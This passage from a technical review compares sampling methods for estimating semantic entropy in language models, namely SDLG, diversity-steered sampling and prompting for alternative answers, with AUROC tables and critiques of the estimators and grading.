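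Since SDLG compares each swap only with the first answer, the alternatives may also repeat one another. In the wardrobe example, "another room" and "a bedroom" both differ from the first answer but hardly differ from each other. Aichberger and colleagues expect SDLG to improve if it takes all the earlier answers into account.

### The entropy formula in the experiments

The score used in the experiments differs from a plain importance-weighted entropy. For ordinary samples, Aichberger and colleagues estimated a cluster's probability by adding up the model's probabilities for its answers, instead of counting draws. In a simulation with four possible answers and two clusters, this method had more bias than counting in small samples, but its variance fell much faster as the sample grew. They write that they used the same approach for SDLG "in addition to" the importance weights. If this means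 multiplying the two, the swapped-in token counts twice, and the Australian example would have an entropy of 0.04 nats instead of 0.39.

The second difference is in the logarithm. Aichberger and colleagues got better results for every semantic entropy method by normalising the cluster probabilities outside the logarithm but not inside it. If the unnormalised cluster probabilities add up to S, the score becomes

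score = entropy of the normalised clusters − ln S.

Two samples can have identical cluster shares even if the answers in one hold 0.9 of the model's probability and the answers in the other hold 0.1. Their scores then differ by 2.2 nats. So the score depends on both the spread of meanings and the total probability of the answers that the sampler found. That total can be informative, since the probability of a single answer predicts errors about as well as semantic entropy does. But the score can improve without the entropy becoming more accurate.

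### How much comes from the estimator

Aichberger and colleagues tested SDLG alongside diverse beam search, with the same four OPT models, ten answers per question and word-overlap (ROUGE-L) threshold of 0.5. There were about 800 questions from TruthfulQA and about 8,000 each from CoQA and TriviaQA, and every method's ten answers included the same first answer. These are the AUROCs:

| Question set | Model | Earlier estimator, ordinary sampling | Corrected estimator, ordinary sampling | Corrected estimator, SDLG |
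|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | OPT-2.7B | 0.405 | 0.846 | 0.920 |
| TruthfulQA | OPT-6.7B | 0.512 | 0.781 | 0.881 |
| TruthfulQA | OPT-13B | 0.453 | 0.896 | 0.956 |
| TruthfulQA | OPT-30B | 0.438 | 0.864 | 0.927 |
| CoQA | OPT-2.7B | 0.717 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| CoQA | OPT-6.7B | 0.739 | 0.764 | 0.759 |
| CoQA | OPT-13B | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.760 |
| CoQA | OPT-30B | 0.745 | 0.767 | 0.768 |
| TriviaQA | OPT-2.7B | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.809 |
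| TriviaQA | OPT-6.7B | 0.803 | 0.822 | 0.829 |
| TriviaQA | OPT-13B | 0.824 | 0.838 | 0.845 |
| TriviaQA | OPT-30B | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.840 |

For OPT-2.7B on TruthfulQA, AUROC rises by 0.515, of which 0.441 comes from the corrected estimator and 0.074 from SDLG. Averaged over the four models, the estimator adds 0.395 on TruthfulQA, 0.022 on CoQA and 0.018 on TriviaQA. SDLG adds 0.074 on TruthfulQA and 0.007 on TriviaQA, and makes no difference on CoQA. Comparing SDLG with semantic entropy as Kuhn and colleagues implemented it would therefore credit the sampling with a gain that comes mostly from the corrected estimator.

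The earlier estimator scored below chance on TruthfulQA for three of the four models. It averages −ln p(c) with each cluster counted once, so a rare alternative in the sample can make a confident answer look uncertain. If a model divides its probability 0.95 to 0.05 between two meanings, the formula gives (0.05 + 3.00) / 2, or 1.52 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The true entropies are 0.20 and 0.69 nats, so the estimator ranks the two cases in the wrong order. This doesn't fully explain why the effect was so much larger on TruthfulQA than on the other sets.

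### Why the TruthfulQA result is uncertain

For OPT-2.7B on TruthfulQA at the 0.5 threshold, the preprint gives two values for ordinary sampling with the corrected estimator, 0.846 in the main table and 0.860 in a fuller appendix table. Using the second value would reduce SDLG's gain from 0.074 to 0.060.

The grading method has a larger effect. TruthfulQA supplies both true and false reference answers, and the preprint scores an answer by its best match with a true reference minus its best match with a false one. Suppose "The Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776" is a true reference, and the same sentence with "July 4" is a false one. They share eight of their ten words, so an answer that repeats the true sentence exactly scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and is counted as wrong because it falls below the 0.5 threshold.

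A stock phrase such as "I have no comment" passes this test more easily, because it matches a true reference without resembling the false ones. In one of the preprint's examples, the model gives that reply when asked whether the politician Ted Cruz has a secret identity, and the reply counts as correct. If many of the correct answers are like this, AUROC on TruthfulQA partly measures how well a score separates refusals to comment from attempts to answer. Separate results for the two kinds of answer would show whether it does.

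Aichberger and colleagues also graded the answers with BLEURT, a trained model that compares the meanings of two texts. At a BLEURT threshold of 0.5, SDLG raised the average AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.805 with ordinary sampling to 0.811, though it did slightly worse for OPT-2.7B. At a threshold of 1.0, the average gain was 0.070. SDLG's large advantage on TruthfulQA therefore depends on the grading method and how strict it is.

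Strictness also matters on TriviaQA. For OPT-2.7B, graded by ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, the results were:

| Threshold for a right answer | Ordinary sampling | SDLG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.783 | 0.782 |
| 0.5 | 0.803 | 0.808 |
| 1.0 (exact match) | 0.830 | 0.845 |

TriviaQA answers are only a few words long, so exact matching is a more reasonable standard there than on TruthfulQA. The gain of 0.015 is small, but the other three models also gained at this threshold. This gain is better evidence for SDLG than the much larger figure from TruthfulQA. The preprint's CoQA results don't support the claim in the conference version's abstract that SDLG consistently outperforms existing methods. On CoQA, SDLG's advantage over ordinary sampling disappears once both use the corrected estimator.

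### More meanings for less computation

SDLG finds more meanings than ordinary sampling. Averaged over the CoQA questions, it produced 19% more semantic clusters after two answers and 74% more after ten. The comparison used the temperature at which ordinary sampling best predicted errors. But AUROC on CoQA did not improve.

One likely reason is that most of the extra meanings came from questions the model had answered correctly. CoQA provides a passage containing the information needed to answer, and in the original tests by Kuhn and colleagues, accuracy was 82.3% on CoQA, compared with 50.6% on TriviaQA. If SDLG finds extra alternatives for right and wrong answers alike, the number of clusters rises without helping to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The extra clusters can also receive very little weight. Under either explanation, the extra meanings can still be real, but a higher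 cluster count alone isn't evidence of a better uncertainty estimate.

SDLG saves computation by reusing the beginning of the first answer. If a swap changes the eighth word of a sentence, the language model doesn't have to generate the first seven again. With a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, SDLG used on average at least 15% fewer arithmetic operations than ordinary sampling on TruthfulQA, 33% fewer on CoQA and 21% fewer on TriviaQA. Scoring the swaps adds one forward and one backward pass through an entailment model with a few hundred million parameters, which takes less computation than generating a single token with a language model of several billion.

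SDLG may save more by needing fewer answers. Aichberger and colleagues write that one SDLG answer usually predicts errors better than up to ten answers from other methods. On CoQA, they are probably comparing SDLG with the older estimators, because ten SDLG answers do no better there than ten ordinary ones with the corrected estimator. For a system with a fixed budget, it would be more useful to compare AUROC at equal computation, using the corrected estimator for every method.

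### Using SDLG with newer models

The OPT models are base models that Meta released in 2022, two years before the preprint appeared. If post-training concentrates the probability on one answer, the swapped-in tokens will have very small weights. Post-training might also make a model more likely to correct a forced beginning, as in the Schweitzer example. The OPT results can't show how much either effect would change SDLG's performance. Park and Cho later reran SDLG as a comparison for their own sampler.

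The substitution score compares the embeddings of words in the entailment model, while the importance score uses the language model's probabilities for the same words, so the two vocabularies have to be matched. OPT and the DeBERTa entailment model divide text into the same tokens, so the software could match them directly. Many other language models, including newer ones, use a different vocabulary. For those, Aichberger and colleagues propose learning a linear transformation between the two sets of embeddings. The OPT experiments did not need this step and therefore did not test it.

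SDLG needs the language model's token probabilities and a way to make the model continue from a chosen beginning, but it doesn't need the model's gradients. A service that returns only finished text doesn't meet these requirements. The method also assumes that the model generates text from left to right, because it keeps everything before the swap and regenerates everything after it. Aichberger and colleagues leave longer outputs such as summaries to future work, and note that judging whether a long output is correct is itself hard. They also suggest that assigning each sentence to a single semantic cluster may be too strict, and that a continuous measure of similarity could relax this.

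## Steering each new answer away from earlier ones

SDLG compares each alternative only with the first answer, so the alternatives can repeat one another. Diversity-steered sampling, which Park and Cho presented at NeurIPS 2025, compares each new answer with all the earlier ones while the language model is still writing it. An entailment model scores how similar in meaning each candidate next token would make the unfinished answer to an earlier one, and the software makes the highest-scoring candidates less likely. In tests on four question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors better with steered answers than with ordinary samples in every case, and slightly better than with SDLG's answers in most. But steering takes much more computation per answer, and the tests did not give each sampler the same amount of computation.

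### The penalty on each candidate token

The first answer is an ordinary sample. For every later answer, the software repeats these steps until the answer ends:

1. The language model computes the probability p of each candidate for the next token.
2. The software adds each candidate in turn to the unfinished answer and pairs the result with every earlier answer.
3. For each pair, the entailment model gives the probability that the first text entails the second and the probability of the reverse. The average of the two is the similarity E, between 0 and 1.
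4. The software takes each candidate's highest E, multiplies it by a penalty strength λ, and subtracts the product from the logarithm of p.
5. It rescales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token from them.

The probability of drawing a token is therefore

q(token) = p(token) × e^(−λE) / Z,

where E is the highest similarity for that token and Z is the sum of p × e^(−λE) over all the candidates.

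Suppose the earlier answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the model has again written "The capital of Australia is". Treat each city as a single token, and let λ be 2. With invented similarities, the next step looks like this:

| Next token | p | Similarity E | Penalty λE | q | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Sydney | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
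| Melbourne | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Canberra is still the most likely answer, but Sydney is four times as likely as before.

Subtracting the same amount from every log-probability changes nothing after rescaling, so only differences between the penalties matter. The probability of repeating the shared opening "The capital of Australia is" therefore barely changes, as long as the entailment model scores the candidates at each of those steps about equally. Diverse beam search, by contrast, would penalise each of those words.

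The software bases the penalty only on the most similar earlier answer, so a meaning that has appeared once gets the same penalty as one that has appeared five times. Once Canberra and Sydney have both appeared, the probabilities for the next answer are 0.78 for Canberra, 0.06 for Sydney and 0.16 for Melbourne. After all three have appeared, the penalties are equal, so the sampler returns to the model's own probabilities. Ten answers drawn this way miss at least one city in 27% of runs, compared with 87% for ordinary sampling. Park and Cho mention the mean or median similarity as gentler alternatives to the maximum.

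A real vocabulary also contains thousands of tokens that would begin a meaningless answer. The penalty has little effect on these tokens, because nonsense doesn't agree with any earlier answer. If they have a combined probability of 0.01 at this step, that probability rises to nearly 0.06 once all three cities have appeared. Some of the steered answers that Park and Cho print for their question about the Hubble constant are nonsense.

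### Judging unfinished answers

An ordinary entailment model is designed to compare two complete texts, but steering has to compare an earlier answer with an unfinished sentence. Park and Cho therefore trained the DeBERTa entailment model further on sentence pairs with one side cut short. The pairs come from MNLI, a public collection that labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The software cuts each sentence after every token in turn, adds a marker that means "unfinished", and keeps the label of the complete pair. A pair with sentences of 20 and 10 tokens gives 29 training examples, the complete pair and 28 shortened versions. The model thus learns to predict how the two sentences will relate once the shortened one is finished.

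The training changes only about 3 million parameters, mainly in the final layers, and hardly affects the model's accuracy on complete pairs (91.0%, compared with 90.8% before). On a test set that also included the shortened pairs, accuracy was 73.3%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. When only one token of a sentence was visible, the model most often gave entailment a probability near one third. It therefore provides little information for steering the first words of an answer.

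A general tendency to score entailment too high would do less harm than errors that differ between candidates, because rescaling removes any error common to all of them. Errors that differ between candidates steer the search in unhelpful directions, but they don't bias the importance weights, because the software computes those weights from the probabilities it actually used.

Steering and grouping match only approximately, although Park and Cho describe them as aligned by design because both rely on entailment. Grouping puts the question before each answer, while steering compares the answers alone. Grouping also requires entailment in both directions, while steering averages the probabilities for the two directions. For example, if an earlier answer gave only the year, an answer with the exact date would have a similarity of about 0.5, so the sampler would penalise it even though the two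 answers belong to different clusters.

### How strong the penalty becomes

If λ is too small, the answers repeat one another as in ordinary sampling, and if it is too large, they become incoherent. Park and Cho adjust it after every token:

new λ = old λ + η × (highest E so far in this step − 0.3),

where the similarity is that of the unfinished answer to its closest earlier answer, and η is a small constant. The target of 0.3 is just below the one third that the entailment model tends to give when it has almost no information. If η were 0.01 and the similarity stayed at 0.8, λ would rise by 0.005 per token and reach 0.15 after 30 tokens.

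They found that starting from λ = 0 works well. The first token then gets no penalty, which is a drawback for short answers, where the first token often determines the meaning. The formula also allows λ to become negative when similarity starts below 0.3. A negative λ would reward agreement with earlier answers until the next adjustments reversed it.

A second rule changes λ from one answer to the next. It raises λ if the variance of the entropy estimates so far is above a target and lowers it if the variance is below. The paper doesn't explain how this rule combines with the starting value of zero. If the first several answers all agree, every entropy estimate so far is zero and so is their variance, so the rule weakens the penalty, even though this is when ordinary sampling is most likely to have missed something. If uneven importance weights make the estimates unstable, the rule raises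 λ, which would tend to make the weights even more uneven.

The values of λ may have been very small. The paper plots λ over roughly the first 30 tokens of several answers, and the highest mark on the scale is 0.15. In the Australian example, λ = 0.15 would lower Canberra's probability only from 0.90 to 0.89, and ten answers would still miss at least one city in about 85% of runs. If the plot is typical, steering seems unlikely to have produced the largest improvements in the results, so the main experiments may have used stronger penalties than those plotted. The paper gives neither η nor the values of λ for those experiments.

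### Models that fill in masked words

LLaDA, one of the four models tested, is a masked diffusion model. It starts from an answer made up entirely of masks and replaces some of them with tokens at each step until no masks remain, so it can fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning. Because SDLG relies on left-to-right generation, it doesn't suit such a model.

Steering needs only a small change. For each position the model is about to fill, the software tries every candidate token, compares the partly masked answer with all the earlier answers, and subtracts the penalty as before. To compare partly masked answers, Park and Cho trained a second version of the entailment model using 20 randomly masked variants of each MNLI pair. Its accuracy was 73.9% on a test set that included masked pairs and 91.1% on complete pairs. In one of their examples, where the first sentence entails the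 second, the probability of entailment stayed high until about two thirds of the second sentence's words were masked.

Weighting the answers is harder with masked diffusion, because the same text can arise by filling the positions in many orders, and its full probability is the sum over all of them. The paper defines an answer's probability as a left-to-right product and gives no separate formula for masked diffusion. One valid choice would be to multiply p/q over the filling steps the sampler took, provided that the rule for choosing positions is the same with and without steering.

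*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites Park and Cho and also concerns repulsion in diffusion models. Measuring a model's own uncertainty with such a sampler would also require importance weights.

### Weighting the steered answers

Every steered answer has an exact importance weight if the model writes from left to right. Dividing p by q at each token and multiplying over the answer gives

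w = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ × e^(λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + … + λₙEₙ).

The software already computes all these quantities to draw the tokens. For Canberra in the table, Z is 0.225 and e^1.9 is 6.69, so the weight is 1.50. An answer close in meaning to an earlier one tends to have a weight above 1, because the sampler lowered its probability, and an answer whose probability the sampler raised tends to have a weight below 1.

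The distribution q changes with each answer because it depends on the answers already drawn. This does not bias the weights, as long as each answer's weight uses the probabilities that applied when the sampler drew it. Whatever the earlier answers were, the next weighted draw represents the model's distribution correctly on average. Park and Cho then compute the self-normalised estimate of semantic entropy in the usual way.

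SDLG's weight depends on a strong assumption about where the swaps fall, and the alternative answers it generates all start from a single first answer. Steered sampling avoids both problems. It draws every token at random, and a finite penalty never reduces a token's probability to zero, so the sampler can return any answer that the model can.

Scoring only the k most probable tokens at each step, an option that saves computation, could undo this advantage. The paper doesn't specify what happens to the other tokens. If the sampler excludes them, weighting can't restore the answers that would have used them. If it keeps them without a penalty, it favours improbable tokens over likely ones that resemble an earlier answer.

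The effective sample size, which measures how even the weights are, stayed above 0.4 of the number of answers, so 16 steered answers counted as at least 6.4 ordinary draws. Park and Cho take this as a sign of acceptable variance. For the single step in the table, the long-run ratio would be 0.72, and three such independent steps would lower it to 0.38. With λ at 0.15, even thirty steps would leave it at about 0.95. A lower limit of only 0.4 therefore also suggests that the penalties were often stronger than the plotted ones.

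### The control variate

Uneven weights make an estimate vary more from one sample to the next. Park and Cho try to reduce this variation with a control variate, a standard statistical technique that uses a second quantity whose true average is known. Suppose a researcher wants the average of h and knows that the average of a related quantity g is exactly 2.0. If g averages 2.3 in the sample, the sample average of h is probably too high as well, so the researcher subtracts α times the excess 0.3 from it. The best choice of α multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between g and h. A correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the variance.

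For semantic entropy, h is −ln p(c), where c is the cluster of the answer, and g is −ln p(answer). The two should be related, since probable answers tend to belong to large clusters. The printed formula is

adjusted entropy = Σ w̃Y − α × Σ w̃(X − μ),

where Y is h, X is g, w̃ is the normalised weight, and the sums run over the answers. The paper defines μ as Σ w̃X, which is the weighted average of X in the same sample. Because the normalised weights add up to 1, the second sum is Σ w̃X − μ, and this is zero for every possible sample.

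In the Australian example, the three draws Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne have normalised weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and their values of X are 0.105, 2.659 and 3.507. The weighted average of X is 0.386. The weighted differences from that average are −0.253, 0.159 and 0.094, which cancel to zero, so the adjusted entropy equals the unadjusted one for any α.

The derivation in the paper's appendix correctly assumes that the true average of g is known in closed form, but it then applies the result to the same formula with the sample's average replacing the true one. The true average of −ln p(answer) is the model's entropy over strings, which can't be computed exactly for free text. The conference version of Park and Cho's paper has the same formula, and the control variate for their other uncertainty measure, which uses pairs of answers, has the same flaw.

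Unless the released code differs from the printed formula, the control variate changed none of the results. Park and Cho applied the same estimator to all the samplers, so the mistake doesn't favour steering over the others. But it does mean that their AUROCs are for plain importance-weighted entropy, and that none of the results support the claim of reduced variance. They promise ablations (tests with parts of the method removed) in the main text, but the appendices contain none for semantic entropy.

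A working control variate may be possible with little extra computation. At each token, the language model's probabilities give the exact average of −ln p for the next token. The control variate would be −ln p for the token drawn minus this average, summed over the answer. Its true average is zero under the model. Experiments would be needed to measure how much variance it removes.

### Results for semantic entropy

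Park and Cho tested steering in the same experiments as diverse beam search, with 16 answers per question and a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3. They used 907 questions from CoQA, 1,000 from TriviaQA, 800 from TruthfulQA and a validation set from AmbigQA. The table gives the mean AUROC and its standard deviation over five subsamples of 200 questions.

| Question set | Model | Ordinary sampling | SDLG | Steered sampling |
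|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | OPT-6.7B | 0.59 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.02 |
| CoQA | OPT-13B | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
| CoQA | Llama 3 8B-Instruct | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |
| CoQA | LLaDA 8B-Instruct | 0.78 ± 0.02 | – | 0.81 ± 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | OPT-6.7B | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | OPT-13B | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
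| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B-Instruct | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | LLaDA 8B-Instruct | 0.81 ± 0.11 | – | 0.86 ± 0.04 |
| AmbigQA | OPT-13B | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.78 ± 0.04 |
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B-Instruct | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |
| AmbigQA | LLaDA 8B-Instruct | 0.70 ± 0.09 | – | 0.76 ± 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA | OPT-6.7B | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |
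| TruthfulQA | OPT-13B | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B-Instruct | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| TruthfulQA | LLaDA 8B-Instruct | 0.85 ± 0.04 | – | 0.94 ± 0.02 |

Steered sampling had a higher mean than ordinary sampling in all fifteen cases. The ranges of one standard deviation around the two means were clearly separate in six cases, including Llama 3 on CoQA. Over the eleven cases without LLaDA, the average AUROC was 0.718 for ordinary sampling, 0.775 for SDLG and 0.806 for steered sampling.

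The advantage over SDLG is less certain. Steering was ahead in nine of the eleven cases, by 0.03 to 0.07, but the ranges overlapped or touched in all nine. SDLG was ahead by 0.01 in the other two, OPT-13B on TriviaQA and Llama 3 on AmbigQA. Overlapping ranges don't prove that two methods are equal, particularly when both are tested on the same question sets. The ranges also reflect only the choice of questions, so they don't show how much the scores would change if each sampler generated new answers.

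Park and Cho suspect that their simplified handling of SDLG's vocabulary worsened its results. They converted each of the language model's tokens to text, then split that text into the entailment model's tokens. This would matter mainly for Llama 3, because OPT already shares its tokens with DeBERTa, the entailment model. But steering's average lead over SDLG was larger for the two OPT models (0.034) than for Llama 3 (0.025), so the vocabulary problem probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

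The scores for ordinary sampling look low compared with those of Aichberger and colleagues. Their corrected estimator, using ordinary samples at the best temperature, gave OPT-6.7B an AUROC of 0.764 on CoQA and 0.822 on TriviaQA, while steered sampling reached 0.75 and 0.82 with the same model and datasets. The comparison isn't direct, because the questions and ROUGE-L thresholds differed, but it suggests that a better estimator and a well-chosen temperature could recover much of what steering gained. Running both samplers with that estimator would show whether they do. It would also help to know which answer to each question Park and Cho graded, because the samplers' AUROCs are directly comparable only if they are for predicting errors in the same answers.

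In their table, steering's average gain over ordinary sampling was about 0.08 on both CoQA and AmbigQA and about 0.10 on TriviaQA, and its average gain over SDLG was about 0.03 on all three. These figures don't show the pattern they describe, in which steering has a clearer advantage on CoQA and AmbigQA, where answers are free-form or questions ambiguous, than on TriviaQA. They also report the same trends at ROUGE-L thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 but give no figures.

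Steering also produced more semantic clusters on CoQA than any other sampler, as expected from a method that penalises repeated meanings. As with SDLG and the tempered samples, no test compared the weighted entropy with the entropy of a very large ordinary sample, so it is unknown whether the weights recover the model's actual entropy.

### What steering costs

The entailment model requires the most computation. For each token, it has to compare every candidate with every earlier answer in both directions. Scoring a full vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would be impractical, so Park and Cho suggest scoring only the k most probable.

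Even then, steering requires many comparisons. Suppose a researcher draws 16 answers of 20 tokens each and scores ten candidates per token. Comparing each answer with every earlier one makes 120 pairs. Multiplying by 20 tokens, ten candidates and two directions gives 48,000 runs of the entailment model for one question. Grouping the 16 finished answers takes at most 240 runs.

If one run took a tenth of the computation needed to generate a token, the comparisons would take as much computation as generating 4,800 tokens, or another 240 ordinary answers. A set of 256 ordinary answers has only an 8% chance of missing a meaning that has a probability of 1%. It needs no importance weights, although the entailment model still has to group the extra answers. The real ratio depends on the two models, the length of the texts and how well the software runs comparisons in batches. Park and Cho call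 their method sample-efficient based on the number of answers, but a comparison at equal computation might favour ordinary sampling.

Steering also takes longer because the answers have to be generated one after another. Ordinary sampling can generate 16 answers in parallel, and SDLG can generate all its alternatives in parallel once it has the first answer and the list of swaps. Park and Cho suggest steering in batches as a compromise. With four batches of four, for example, the answers within a batch could repeat one another, but each batch would avoid the meanings found in earlier ones. Stopping when the entropy estimate settles would also save time, but if the first few answers agree, the estimate stays at zero and sampling could stop before it finds any alternative.

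## Asking the model for other answers

Beam search, SDLG and steered sampling all need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. Users of these services can still get more varied answers by changing the prompt. They can ask for several answers at once, show the model its earlier answers and ask for another, or suggest an answer to see whether the model's next one changes. But the answers then come from the model's distribution for the new prompt, not for the original question.

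### Requesting answers together or in turn

Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared three ways of getting several answers:

- **Parallel sampling** sends the same prompt several times, as ordinary sampling does.
- **Enumeration** asks for several different answers in one prompt, and the model writes them one after another.
- **Iteration** asks for one answer at a time, and each new prompt includes the answers so far.

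They tested five Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each problem has one right result, but there are many ways to word the solution or arrange the steps. All three methods used a temperature of 0.6, so even the parallel answers varied less than they would have at temperature 1. Parallel sampling and iteration aimed for five solutions, while enumeration left the number to the model. These are averages over the five models:

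| | Parallel | Enumeration | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable solutions per problem | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 87% | 85% |
| Distinct word sequences | 41% | 70% | 65% |
| Distinct calculation steps | 36% | 61% | 63% |
| Different final results per problem | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

Enumeration and iteration varied the wording and the steps, but not the final results. For four of the five models, both methods gave fewer different results than parallel sampling. With the 14-billion-parameter model, however, iteration raised the number of different results from 1.05 to 1.25, while accuracy fell from 94% to 73%. Since each problem has only one right result, the extra ones were errors, though Troshin and colleagues note that badly formatted output may explain some of the lost accuracy. An uncertainty measure that compares final results would have gained little from either method.

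Shorter lists also raise enumeration's diversity scores. The wording score divides the number of distinct word sequences by the total number, so five identical solutions score 20% and three identical solutions score 33%. Iteration produced as many solutions as parallel sampling and still scored much higher, so list length doesn't explain the whole effect.

One likely reason that enumerated solutions agree is that four of the five models reason at length before answering. With enumeration, such a model writes one chain of reasoning and then all of its solutions. If that reasoning has already reached a result, the solutions will probably share it. Parallel sampling repeats the reasoning for each sample, so it has more chances to reach a different result.

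Enumeration needs one call to the model, but each token takes longer to generate as the output grows. Iteration needs one call per answer, and each call has to wait for the one before. Parallel sampling takes the least time on hardware that can run several calls at once. Troshin and colleagues did not test whether the answers from any of the three methods predict errors. Most models were near 90% accurate on these problems, which left few alternative results to find.

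### Why these answers rarely have importance weights

A service that returns only text doesn't provide the probabilities needed to weight these answers. Even with token probabilities, the weights tend to be too uneven to use. Suppose a model has answered Canberra and the next prompt asks for a different answer. The model gives Sydney with probability 0.75, Melbourne with 0.24 and Canberra with 0.01. Under the original question these probabilities were 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90, and dividing them by the new probabilities gives weights of 0.09, 0.13 and 90. Most samples would not contain Canberra a second time, and in the few that did, it would have nearly all the weight.

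Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because the probability of a final answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Nobody can compute that sum, so the practical way to estimate it is ordinary sampling, which means asking the original question many times.

*Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) makes the same criticism of prompts that ask for different answers, and adds that they don't guarantee variety. Sato builds instead on arithmetic sampling, an existing method that spreads answers out without changing the model's probabilities. An ordinary sampler in effect picks random points on a line from 0 to 1, where each answer occupies a length equal to its probability. Arithmetic sampling picks one point at random and spaces the others evenly along the line from there, wrapping around at the end.

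In the Australian example, Canberra occupies the line from 0 to 0.90 and the ten points are 0.10 apart, so nine always land on Canberra and one on another city. The estimated entropy is therefore 0.33 nats every time, close to the true 0.39, whereas ten ordinary draws often give zero. Each answer on its own still follows the model's distribution, so the sample needs no weights. But the method requires control over how the software draws tokens, which a text-only service doesn't offer.

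### Why post-trained models repeat themselves

Prompting for alternatives has become popular partly because post-trained models repeat themselves so much. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When asked to pick A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it picked A every time. A higher temperature would hardly help. In some of these tests, the log probabilities of the top two tokens differed by at least 14, and getting a 70:30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of about 17, far above the service's maximum of 2.

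In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of variety in models' answers to the human ratings used in post-training. In 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, the response with the higher probability under a base model (one without post-training) tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They call this preference for familiar text "typicality bias".

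They argue mathematically that training on such ratings raises each answer's probability to a power γ greater than 1 and then rescales the results, as long as the answers are otherwise equally good. This is equivalent to applying a temperature of 1/γ to whole answers. If γ is 3, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and the entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.64 nats. The argument fits jokes and poems better than factual questions, where raters may also reward correctness.

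Zhang and colleagues then measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, after each stage of post-training. Their score is based on how much the poems differ in meaning, which a separate model represents as lists of numbers. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses, and to 10.8% after training on human preferences. Most of the fall therefore came before preference training, the stage at which typicality bias is supposed to reduce variety.

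Jang and colleagues also found that narrowing began early. They measured total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. For OLMo 2, an open model with published checkpoints, the distance between the requested distribution and the actual one was 0.24 before post-training. It rose to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The distance also rose, from 0.20 to 0.45, for a Mistral model whose published description mentions no training on human preferences.

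Other evidence suggests that preference training causes more of the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After post-training, the answers to between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions formed a single semantic cluster, so the semantic entropy for those questions would be zero. The cause probably differs between models and tasks, but drawing more samples in the ordinary way is unlikely to reveal much on such questions.

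### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks the model for several responses and a probability for each. Their standard prompt is a request for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, or only responses with a probability below 0.10. They argue that a post-trained model answers a direct request with its most typical response, but that the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a distribution. That distribution can resemble the one the model learned before post-training. On the Tulu poems, Verbalized Sampling kept the variety score at about 30%, compared with 10.8% for direct requests.

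They also tested Verbalized Sampling on 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as "Name a US state". Each method produced 100 answers per question, with Verbalized Sampling producing 20 per call. It found more of the right answers than asking directly or simply asking for a list, and almost all of its answers were correct.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* raises doubts about whether asking for probabilities is what helps. This 2026 paper measured the share of possible answers that a model covered when asked for up to 100:

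| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

On these simple questions, a plain request for a list was at least as good as the original Verbalized Sampling prompt for both models. In human ratings from Zhang and colleagues, the list also accounted for much of the gain in the variety of jokes. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters scored variety at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. For poems and stories, however, most of the gain appeared only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

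### What the stated probabilities describe

Stated probabilities could substitute for the missing importance weights if they were accurate. Whether they are accurate depends on what they should match: the model's own answers, the frequency of answers among people or in training text, or the chance that each answer is right.

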